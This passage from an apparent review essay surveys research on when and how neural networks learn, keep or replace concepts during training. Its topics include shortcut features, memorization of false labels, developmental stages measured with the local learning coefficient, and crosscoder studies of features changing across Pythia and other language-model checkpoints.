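These networks had previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may already have learned to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on split pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half was always a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the two halves agreed in every training picture, the networks relied entirely on the top half. Among pictures whose halves conflicted, they misclassified every one in the worst group. A simple classifier trained on the networks' activations could still identify the bottom half accurately if it showed a digit or clothing, but not if it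 showed a vehicle. When the halves agreed in only 99 percent of the training pictures, the classifier could identify all three kinds.

So the harder feature can form alongside the shortcut, and Shah and colleagues' tests of what a network relies on would miss it. In terms of the conditions for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopted, the activations carry the information, but in the most extreme cases the network does not visibly use it.

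Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer, which turns features into scores, and trained a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. They left the earlier layers unchanged. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 75 to 93 percent on ordinary Waterbirds and from 47 to 88 percent on hair color, about as high as with the best methods that retrain the whole network.

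Retraining the last layer works better for some shortcuts than others. When shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies by shape only 21 percent of the time. Training a new last layer on pictures without their usual textures raised that to 34 percent, but training a whole network on such pictures gave 81 percent. Some of the texture bias is therefore in the features themselves.

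These networks kept the shortcut they had learned early because it continued to work on the training data. Where they learned the real feature, they added it without replacing the shortcut. In these experiments, surviving training didn't show that a concept was reliable, because the networks' reliance on the background survived too.

### False labels

Experiments with false labels give the opposite result. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20 to 80 percent of the training labels with random ones, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy on pictures held back from training peaked while the networks still got many training labels wrong, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Accuracy also falls late in training in anti-grokking, but with labels that are all correct.

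The researchers also tracked the complexity of what the networks had learned by counting the pictures for which a tiny change could flip the network's answer. The count rose sharply as the networks went from learning the real pattern to learning the false labels.

A separate experiment trained 100 networks on real data and 100 on random data, each for a single epoch from a different random start. The networks trained on real data tended to get the same pictures right and the same ones wrong, while pictures in the random data differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that networks learn patterns shared by many real examples early in training, which pure memorization wouldn't require.

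In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues randomly changed 40 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10. For many of the mislabeled pictures, their network first predicted the true label and later memorized the false one.

They proved that the same thing happens in a much simpler model, which separates two clusters of points by a weighted sum of their coordinates. Each example pushes the weights toward its own label, with a strength equal to the gap between the label and the model's prediction. At the start, the model gives both classes a probability of about 0.5, so all the pushes are about equally strong. If 80 of 100 examples have the right label, the total push toward the true rule is 80 × 0.5 = 40, against 20 × 0.5 = 10 for the false labels.

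Once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8, each correctly labeled example pushes with a strength of only 0.2 and each falsely labeled one with 0.8. The 80 correct examples and the 20 false ones then each push with a total strength of 16, which cancels out, so progress on the shared rule stops. But every example also has quirks of its own, and pushes based on those don't cancel out. If the points have nearly as many coordinates as there are examples, the model can use the quirks to fit each false label separately, and it eventually memorizes them all.

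To prevent this, Liu, Razavian and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the network's outputs toward a running average of its earlier outputs. This raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82 to 89 percent when 40 percent of the labels were randomized, and from 54 to 74 percent when 80 percent were. It also helped with label errors that had not been planted, raising accuracy from 69 to 73 percent on a million clothing pictures from shopping websites, where an estimated 38.5 percent of labels were wrong.

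Liu, Razavian and colleagues improved their networks by holding on to the answers they gave early in training, although Nam and colleagues had improved theirs by distrusting such answers.

### Why the same order gives opposite answers

The two families of experiments differ in which pattern is true, but the networks learn in much the same way in both. In the clusters, the networks learned the true rule early because most labels agreed with it. Color also agreed with the label in 99 percent of the digit pictures. Once a network has learned the color rule, a 3 in the wrong color has a high loss that falls late, just as a mislabeled picture would. Nam and colleagues make this connection and cite the experiments of Arpit and colleagues.

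Losses alone therefore can't show whether a difficult example is a mistake to ignore or a valuable exception. Liu, Razavian and colleagues describe some methods for false labels that train only on the examples with low loss. Just Train Twice instead repeats the examples the first network got wrong. Training only on low-loss examples would presumably strengthen the color rule in the colored digits, and using Just Train Twice on randomly mislabeled pictures would presumably make the network memorize false labels sooner. The researcher has to know whether the data has a shortcut or false labels, and can't determine this from the order of learning.

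The same reasoning suggests that early learning would fail if most labels in a category were wrong in the same way. If a worker had labeled nearly all the trucks as cars, the network should learn the false label first, because it would be the common pattern.

Frequency isn't the whole explanation, because in the colored digits, color and shape predicted each other equally well and the networks still favored color. Simplicity also matters. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, describe simplicity as a property of the data. They found that networks first distinguish classes of pictures by simple statistics such as the mean (the average value of each pixel) and the covariance (how pairs of pixels vary together). The networks use patterns that involve more pixels at once only later in training. This held for a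 single artificial neuron, which the researchers could analyze mathematically, and for several kinds of image network trained on CIFAR-10.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) takes up the same idea, and *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) uses it to support its main argument. The general claim that any model trained to classify in the usual way learns simple statistics first remains a conjecture.

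This idea fits both families of experiments. The average value of each pixel reveals a digit's color, but its shape depends on relationships among many pixels. Random false labels match no simple statistic, so networks fit them last. The idea may also help explain why memorizing comes first in grokking, since knowing only one number in a modular sum doesn't help predict the answer.

### Early features take up more room

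Learning order also affects how features look to a researcher who examines a trained network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used only real features, so truth was not at issue, and trained networks to output all of them. In their first experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even, which can't be determined from only three of them.

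The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and by the end of training it predicted both perfectly on new inputs. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activations just before the output. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned the easy feature, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one. A plot of the activations along their two main directions of variation showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

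To separate the effects of difficulty and learning order, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can encode the hard feature in several ways. When the researchers counted every pattern in the four relevant entries, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both together.

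Features present in 10 percent of the examples also took up less of the representation than equally difficult features present in half, even though the networks output both with perfect accuracy.

These biases don't always favor the feature learned early. When the researchers trained image networks to report an object's color, texture and shape, the networks learned color most easily and shape most slowly. Color dominated the final representation in plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated in ResNets, whose connections let information skip layers. In a different task with three objects per picture, ResNets favored color and texture over shape, so the result depends on the design of both the network and the task.

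*Representation biases* (2025) repeats the finding that features learned first tend to be favored and adds that other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. It also restates that learning order doesn't fully explain the gap between easy and hard features.

If this is right, a feature's prominence is weak evidence that the network relies on it more than on other features, and no evidence that the feature is true. Researchers who look for the strongest patterns in a network's activations will tend to find the simple ones learned early. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, they would have overlooked a feature that the network used as successfully as the prominent one.

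| Experiment | What networks learned first | Was it real? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming digits whose color usually matches (Nam and colleagues) | Color | No, it fails when the colors change |
| Naming the color in the same pictures (Nam and colleagues) | Color | Yes |
| Birds on matching backgrounds (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues) | Mainly the background, judging by early errors | No, it fails for birds in unusual places |
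| One simple feature and 49 harder ones (Shah and colleagues) | Probably the simple one, but they measured only final reliance | Yes, as long as the source of the data stays the same |
| Digits and photographs with random labels mixed in (Arpit and colleagues) | The pattern in the correctly labeled examples | Yes |
| Photographs with 40 percent of labels changed (Liu, Razavian and colleagues) | The true labels, even for many mislabeled pictures | Yes |
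| One entry, and the odd or even sum of four others (Lampinen and colleagues) | The single entry | Yes, and so was the sum |

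## Developmental stages measured in small transformers

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Ordinary training text has no planted shortcut or false label to look for, so researchers in this field first try to find stages by measurement, then work out what changed in each one.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified developmental stages in two small transformers using the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity from singular learning theory. Most of these stages coincided with recognizable changes inside the networks. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the central empirical result of the developmental approach.

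One network was a language model with about 3 million weights that learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. It had two layers of attention heads and none of the neuron layers that transformers normally have. The other network had about 50,000 weights and learned regression exercises like those of Carroll and colleagues, but with four coefficients. Every exercise had new coefficients, so the network had no list of tasks to memorize.

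### Finding stages from a curve

To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, a program starts from the trained weights and takes many small random steps. One force pulls it toward weights with low loss and another keeps it near the starting point. The program records the loss along the way, and the estimate is

LLC ≈ multiplier × (average loss at the nearby settings − loss at the checkpoint)

For the language model, the multiplier was about 21.7. In an invented example where wandering raised the loss by an average of 2 at one checkpoint and 3 at a later one, the estimate would rise from about 43 to about 65. The later solution would count as more complex because it tolerates less disturbance.

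Hoogland and colleagues repeated this at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a boundary wherever it leveled off. They borrowed the idea from the theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner can rest in one solution and then move quickly to another. A plateau suggests that the network has paused near a solution, and the rise or fall between two plateaus is a developmental stage. Each network had five:

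| Stage | Language model, steps | Main change | Regression model, steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Word-pair statistics | 0–1,000 | A guess that ignores the examples |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences | 1,000–40,000 | In-context learning |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | First part of the induction circuit | 40,000–126,000 | Specialization to typical inputs |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rest of the induction circuit | 126,000–320,000 | Further specialization |
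| 5 | After 17,000 | None found | After 320,000 | None found |

The LLC can be measured without knowing the final algorithm, unlike Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss. But it doesn't identify what changed, so Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests for each stage. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature missed three of the four stage boundaries. When the researchers trained each network from five random starts, the language model's first four stages and all five of the regression model's stages appeared every time. Three of the five language models had extra boundaries late in training, where the estimates were too noisy to interpret.

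### From word pairs to copying

In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which token usually follows the current one. After "strugg", for example, "le" is a good guess. The researchers compared the model's predictions with how often each token followed each other token in the training text. The mismatch was smallest at about the first stage boundary, where it was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value.

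Word-pair statistics are crude but true of the text. The model's predictions later moved away from them because the rest of the sentence allows better predictions. It is less clear what happened to the parts of the model that had learned the pairs. Hoogland and colleagues measured how closely the predictions matched the pair frequencies, which doesn't show whether the model discarded its knowledge of pairs or kept it and used more context to correct it. It seems more likely that the model kept it, since "le" is still a good guess after "strugg", but confirming this would require finding the responsible weights and ablating them at later checkpoints.

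In the second stage, the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens, such as "L", "in" and "ux" in "Linux". To separate this from general improvement, the researchers compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model also started to use each token's position. Removing the positional information made almost no difference before step 900 but raised the loss afterward, so this change was an addition to what the model already used.

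The third and fourth stages produced an induction circuit, like the one in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate it with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where their model receives the surname "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". "urs" is not a likely continuation of "D" in ordinary English, so the model predicts it badly the first time the name appears. But a previous-token head in the first layer attaches to "urs" the information that "D" came just before it. When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses that information to locate "urs" and raise its score as the next token. This also works for names that never appeared in the training data.

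The researchers tested for the two kinds of head with sequences of random tokens. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during stages 3 and 4. In stage 4, two second-layer heads began attending to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. Over the same period, the model's loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to its loss on the 50th, which means it was making better use of the preceding text.

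During stage 2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began writing to and reading from the same part of the model's activations, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. Some first-layer heads also started attending more to the previous token in that stage, which would help with common sequences. The induction circuit therefore seems to have absorbed earlier structure. The model also lost some earlier structure, as connections between the future induction heads and other first-layer heads later weakened. Neither memorized sequences nor induction makes the other unnecessary, because memorized sequences cover strings that are common everywhere, while induction covers strings that recur within a single text.

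The evidence so far concerns timing. Olsson and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence that the circuit causes the ability. They changed the attention calculation so that a single layer could also perform the previous-token head's function. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then developed an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never acquire, and deeper models developed it earlier.

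Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model. It too matched the word-pair statistics best at step 900, and it began using positions at the same time. In this model, however, step 900 was the second boundary, because the LLC had already leveled off once at around step 400, for reasons the researchers didn't investigate. The same stage number can therefore correspond to different concepts, even in two closely related models.

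### A general method that narrows

The regression model began by predicting roughly zero for every task, which is the best guess without using the examples because the coefficients averaged zero. The average squared prediction fell to 0.1, below the 0.125 variance of the noise in the answers. When the researchers gave similar models a limited list of tasks, the models first moved toward the average of the list, as Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts.

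In the second stage, the model learned to estimate the coefficients from the examples. While it got better at using the first few examples, it temporarily got worse at using later ones.

The model kept its early guess of zero as a default for a long time. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, it stopped predicting zero for ordinary exercises but moved closer to zero for those with unusually large or small x values. By about step 23,000, it could handle moderately large values but still predicted near zero for extreme ones. Turnbull and Simon's rough estimate ignores the size of the x values, so it would be very inaccurate for large ones. The model's improvement on moderately large values therefore suggests that it had learned something closer to real regression, although its errors on these inputs don't show which formula it was using.

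In the third and fourth stages, the model kept improving on typical exercises but got worse when the x values were large. From about step 75,000, it moved away from its old default for extreme inputs, and its errors grew when the spread of the x values was more than about three times the usual setting. It continued to improve on exercises with unusually large coefficients. The model could still learn in context, but it had specialized in a narrower range of inputs, whereas Carroll and colleagues' networks specialized in particular tasks.

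The model's internal structure also became simpler. Many of the weights that scale activations just before the output shrank to zero, so the output depended on only a handful of dimensions. Several attention heads settled into patterns that no longer depended on the input. The LLC fell sharply over these stages, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the vanished weights explain part of the fall. They used no weight decay, so ordinary training shrank the weights by itself, as Varma and colleagues suspected it could. Nobody has shown that the simplification caused the errors on large inputs.

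### The same example can help and then harm

If a network learns in stages, one training example should teach it different things at different times. Lee, Smith and colleagues tested this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) by measuring influence, or how much giving one example more weight would change the loss on another. Most methods for tracing a model's behavior back to its training data calculate influence once, at the end of training.

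The first experiment used a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of a few animals and plants. Such networks separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While the network was learning the first distinction, extra weight on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on the dog raised the loss on the sparrow. Retraining the network without the dog gave a similar pattern. Removing examples for only a short period had the largest effect when the estimated influence was at its peak.

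The theory of Bayesian learning predicts such peaks. Suppose a learner assigns probability p to an old solution and 1 − p to a new one. The two examples then have an extra connection of strength

p × (1 − p) × (difference in loss on the first example) × (difference in loss on the second)

where each difference is between the old solution and the new one. If both differences are 2, the extra connection is 1.0 when the solutions are equally probable, but only 0.19 when one of them has a probability of 95 percent. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most.

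This network's early distinction between animals and plants is correct, and later stages subdivide the two categories without overturning it. The network only has to unlearn an overly broad inference, that whatever is true of dogs is also true of sparrows. An early concept can therefore be sound even if a network draws some wrong conclusions from it.

Lee and colleagues also found that influence changed during training in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Influence among tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to grow at around step 128, continued to grow for about 30,000 steps, and then appeared to decline. Tigges and colleagues (2024) had found that the induction circuit in these models followed a similar course. In another experiment, giving repeated patterns extra weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so beforehand.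 The point at which a concept appears therefore depends partly on when the relevant examples get extra weight.

### Stages in an agent that learns from rewards

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their network controlled a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid and received a larger reward for shorter routes. In one setup, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest.

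At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region by a fixed route that passed through the cheese if possible. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped sharply while the LLC rose. The researchers call this pattern "opposing staircases."

The first policy works when the cheese is in the corner, its most common location, and fails almost everywhere else. If the cheese were always in the corner, training would put little pressure on the network to learn anything more. The final policy still sends the mouse to the corner when the cheese is there, so it keeps the part of the early behavior that was right. But Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by how the mouse moved, and similar movements don't show that the network still used the same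 circuits.

During the last stage, the LLC gradually declined in every run even though the policy barely changed. A network can evidently keep reorganizing its weights after its behavior has settled, so someone who looks only at internal changes may overestimate how much a concept has changed.

### Checking the geometry against a known circuit

If the LLC reflects what a circuit does, it should change when the circuit changes. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights.

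They describe three obstacles to using the local learning coefficient (LLC). Models of this size rarely have a circuit identified by other means, so there is nothing to check the LLC against. The usual sampling program moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions, but restraining the weights enough to prevent this produces an estimate that reflects only the restraint. Close to the trained weights, nearly all of the estimate comes from ordinary curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises, so the LLC may add little to simpler measures.

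The researchers used interventions to trace how the model matches brackets, which gave them a circuit for comparison. They assigned roles to 26 of its 144 components (attention heads and neuron layers). Removing the part of the activations that tracks open brackets reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60 percent. They then measured how the loss responds to changes in each component at all 154 public checkpoints, using only changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

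Between checkpoints, a component's total curvature and the damage from ablating it tended to rise and fall together, with a typical correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the correlation between a component's curvature and the typical damage across all components was almost as high, at 0.50, so total curvature mostly followed the development of the whole model.

The researchers also counted the directions in which a component's weights can't move freely, a quantity closer to the LLC. This count was more specific to each component, but among the 26 components in the circuit, its changes barely correlated with changes in ablation damage (0.09). Their explanation is that a component already in the circuit can become more important without constraining any additional directions. A method that tracks only this count could therefore miss a shift in how much the model relies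 on an existing circuit, which a study of turnover needs to detect.

At the end of training, an LLC estimate ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. So far the comparison covers one model and one artificial task.

The bracket experiment also makes it harder to say which concepts are early. A simple classifier could estimate how deeply the brackets were nested from the untrained model's activations, capturing 86 percent of the variation. The model had to learn the distance to the last unmatched bracket, for which the share captured rose from 3 to 68 percent. A researcher who dated concepts by when a classifier could first read them would conclude that the model had a concept of nesting depth before it had learned anything.

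### Sampling, theory and direction

Strictly, the LLC is defined only where no small change to the weights can lower the loss, which usually isn't the case in the middle of training. The sampling program may then find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which can make the estimate negative. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) avoids comparing with the checkpoint's loss by measuring how much the loss varies among nearby weight settings. But programs usually calculate each loss from a small batch of examples, so some of the measured variation comes from differences between batches rather than between settings.

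In five networks trained on handwritten digits, Cai estimated that batch noise made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected measure after 40 passes through the data. From then until pass 100, the uncorrected measure fell in every network, but with the noise subtracted, it reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. The same training runs could therefore appear to be getting simpler or more complex, depending on whether the noise was subtracted. Hoogland and colleagues used a different estimator, so this doesn't refute their stages. They restrained the sampling strongly enough to get stable estimates and reused the same random numbers at each checkpoint to smooth the curve. But they acknowledge that the stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau.

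The gap between Bayesian theory and gradient descent is unresolved here too. The theory's standard transitions raise the LLC, as in the mouse experiment. The theory doesn't yet explain why the LLC fell during stage 3 of the language model or the last stages of regression. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have matched boundaries to events only after training, and have not yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

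Even a perfectly measured stage boundary would not show whether the new solution is closer to the truth. The LLC fell both while the language model was building a circuit that can copy names it has never seen and while the regression model was losing its ability to handle large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by testing the networks on random tokens and unusual exercises.

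## Features and circuits followed through the training of language models

Networks trained on arithmetic and artificial tasks replace their circuits, though not always with better ones. There is no known correct solution to check against for language models trained on ordinary text, but researchers can still follow their features from one checkpoint to the next. They have found considerable turnover, but much of it involves features that came from the random starting weights or were too narrow, rather than false.

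### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Much of this evidence comes from the crosscoder, a tool that builds on the sparse autoencoder. A layer of a language model produces a list of numbers at each position in a text, 768 of them in the 160-million-weight version of Pythia. A single number rarely means much by itself. Models seem to encode many more features than the list has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of these directions and rebuilds each list as a sum of a few entries. Researchers work out what an entry stands for by reading the passages where it is most active.

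Dictionaries fitted to separate checkpoints list their entries in different orders, so someone has to match them up afterward. The project *sparse features through time* did this for a 70-million-weight Pythia model and found that simpler features came first. A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. At any position in a text, each feature has one activation level, which all the checkpoints share, and a separate arrow for each checkpoint. Leaving out a constant,

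activations at checkpoint t ≈ sum over all features of (activation level × arrow at checkpoint t)

Training makes this sum as accurate as possible while using few features and keeping the arrows short. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, a long arrow there would make the sum less accurate, so training shrinks it almost to zero. The arrow's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If the arrow turns between checkpoints, the model has changed the direction in which it encodes the feature.

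Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 on the word "dogs," and its arrow is 0.05 long at step 500 and 1 long at step 5,000. The feature then contributes 0.1 to the activations at the earlier checkpoint and 2 at the later one.

### Features that stay and features that fade

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. The larger of the two main dictionaries had 98,304 features. To check whether the length of a feature's arrow reflects how well a checkpoint represents that feature, they trained simple classifiers to tell from the checkpoint's activations where the feature was active. The classifiers made fewer errors when the arrow was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between arrow length and error.

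Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialized network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points. The decaying features are weak evidence for the pessimist's view, because the model never learned them. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a dictionary can find directions that respond to particular words even before the model has learned anything about language.

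The features that formed during training mostly lasted. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present at a checkpoint if its arrow was longer than 0.3, and most were present at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 of them, or 66 percent. Most of these features must therefore have formed early and lasted for nearly all of the remaining training. For the rest, we can't tell from the count whether a feature vanished or formed late.

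The arrows also turned sharply at around step 1,000. A typical feature's directions before and after that point were almost unrelated, while later changes were gradual. A researcher who recorded a direction at step 500 and looked for it at the end of training would probably conclude that the model had dropped the feature. But many of these features had hardly formed by step 500, and a very short arrow's direction may be mostly noise, so the turn doesn't show that the model moved thousands of finished concepts.

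More complex features tended to reach full strength later, but the relationship was weak. When a language model rated 100 features for complexity, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength. Peak time therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity, which makes it a poor guide to how complex a feature is.

Ge and colleagues also traced which features the smaller model used to choose the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are." Features for plural nouns came first, followed by those for the phrase between the noun and the verb. Two features marked the end of such a phrase, one more accurately than the other. These two and a third feature each contributed the most to the right answer at different points in training. So the model changed which features it relied on for this small task, but it did not simply replace an inaccurate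 feature with an accurate one.

### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked more closely at features that affect grammar. They used one-billion-weight versions of Pythia and of two other families with public checkpoints, OLMo and BLOOM. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to two or three checkpoints at a time. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided that effect by the feature's total across checkpoints. A feature with effects of 6, 3 and 1 at three checkpoints has scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

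Five features from Pythia illustrate the range:

| What the feature detects | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans," as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Names and titles of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

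During training, detectors for particular word pieces lost influence and features for whole grammatical classes gained it. The early detectors were accurate, but what they detected was too narrow. The "ans" detector correctly identified those letters, but they are an unreliable sign of the plural, since "vans" is plural and "Hans" is not. The detector is still better than nothing until the model has a broader feature for plurals.

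The feature for people in the plural suggests that training can weaken more than crude features. It is fairly abstract and correct, yet its effect fell by more than half between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed. Other features had probably taken over part of its role, since many of the 100 most influential features mattered almost exclusively at one of those two checkpoints. The influence of the feature for "woman" also dropped, but then partly recovered.

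These results don't necessarily contradict the long lifetimes that Ge and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A feature can remain in the activations but have less effect on the model's output. The timing also differs. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so it reaches one billion tokens at about step 500, before most of the lasting features had formed. Bayazit and colleagues also selected features for their effect on verb agreement, so their results don't show what share of all early features disappeared.

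Early in training, some features in BLOOM, a multilingual model, worked in only one language. Later, the model made more use of features shared by several languages, such as one that responds to relative pronouns, including "who" in English and "que" in French. An English-only feature can be correct for English, so a model that merges it into a broader one keeps what was right about it. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of what Hindi did share concerned punctuation. A broader feature is better only where the languages work the same way. In Hindi, a verb may agree with its object instead of its subject, so a single agreement rule for all the languages would have been less accurate.

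Features can also disappear because the data changes. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer model on English and the programming language Python, then trained copies further on either children's stories or another programming language, Lua. Only 959 features, about 6 percent of the dictionary, survived in either copy. One that vanished in the Lua copy had responded to error-handling code in Python. The feature was as accurate as before, but the new training data contained no Python. The 6 percent figure is probably too low, because Horn and Elliott fitted a separate dictionary to each model and counted a feature as surviving only if its activity correlated above 0.8 with that of a feature in the new dictionary.

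### Knowing the answer before giving it

A feature's age also depends on which part of the model a researcher examines. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the unembedding, the table of weights that turns a model's final activations into a score for every token. Each token has its own row, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying each final activation by the corresponding number in that row and adding up the results.

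A score can therefore change because the activations changed, because the row changed, or both. For example, if each is a single number, and the activation rises from 1 to 2 while the row rises from 1 to 3, their product, the score, rises from 1 to 6. The new activation alone would have added 1 and the new row alone 2, so the remaining 2 of the increase comes from the two changing together. These causes can't be separated from the scores alone.

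The researchers fitted crosscoders to the rows themselves, using 32 checkpoints per model from three Pythia models and the seven-billion-weight OLMo-2. In Pythia, the table changed most between about steps 500 and 1,600, within the first 1.1 percent of training. By then, simple classifiers could tell from a token's row whether the token belonged to categories such as animals. In the 160-million-weight model, their typical accuracy rose from chance before training to 87 percent at the end, and all 35 categories were recognizable by step 1,000.

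The features' fates varied widely between models. Nearly all of those in the largest Pythia model persisted, while most of those in OLMo-2 emerged late. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, 24 percent of the features peaked early and decayed. But when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256 and fitted a new dictionary, that share fell to 0.02 percent, so almost all the early decay had depended on including checkpoints close to the random start. They suggest that some of the decaying features may record how common each word is, which the model learns first. Those features would then be a useful early stage of learning rather than errors, but the researchers haven't tested this.

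The activations also contained information that the model wasn't yet using in its answers. By step 512, a classifier reading the final activations of the largest Pythia model could predict almost perfectly whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, but the model still chose between the two verbs at chance. Dating the concept by the model's answers would therefore have placed it too late.

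To see what controls the delay, the team trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. A fourfold increase in its learning rate halved the number of steps before a typical feature peaked, from 64 to 32, and a fourfold decrease doubled it to 128. The models' answers caught up with their activations sooner when the unembedding learned faster. Final losses were nearly the same. The team ran each learning rate only once, but as in the grokking experiments, changing a training setting changed when a concept appeared.

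### How a dictionary can mislead

Researchers can use crosscoders to count lasting and vanished features, but the counts depend partly on the dictionary. He and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2026) that dictionaries trained from different random starts contain partly different features. In He and colleagues' own results, the shares of early, persistent and late features changed with the size of the dictionary and how strongly training favored using few features. The timing of the main change was more consistent. It fell in the same period in 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia, and in an adjacent period in the other.

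A dictionary may also split one feature into two. Ge and colleagues found a few such cases among very active features. If one half covers mainly early checkpoints and the other mainly late ones, a single lasting concept will look like one feature replacing another. Merging unrelated features into one entry should be less common because it makes the activations harder to reconstruct.

Crosscoders also can't represent a gradually broadening concept as a single feature. A feature's vector can shrink or turn between checkpoints, but its activation levels are shared across all of them, so it can't respond to "vans" at one checkpoint and to all plural nouns at the next. The crosscoder would need two features, one that fades and one that grows. Some of the turnover from word pieces to grammatical classes could therefore be one concept broadening, which gives much less reason to distrust early concepts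 than outright replacement does.

Some of what a model learns may not appear in the dictionary, since the dictionaries of unembedding rows accounted for only 81 to 92 percent of the variation. Ge and colleagues also found that the loss fell rapidly before most features had formed, while the models were learning the frequencies of words and word pairs. If that knowledge is spread across the activations rather than divided into distinct features, a crosscoder will miss the earliest concepts, whose survival is in question.

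Researchers also have no independent list of the real features in text. They can read the passages that activate a feature and call it "plural nouns," but Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are partly subjective. A wrong label could make a feature seem to change its meaning or to be wrong when the only error is in the label.

### Different heads, same algorithm

Crosscoders follow what a model represents, while *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows the components that carry out a task. The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Its main example was the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to," which should continue with "Mary."

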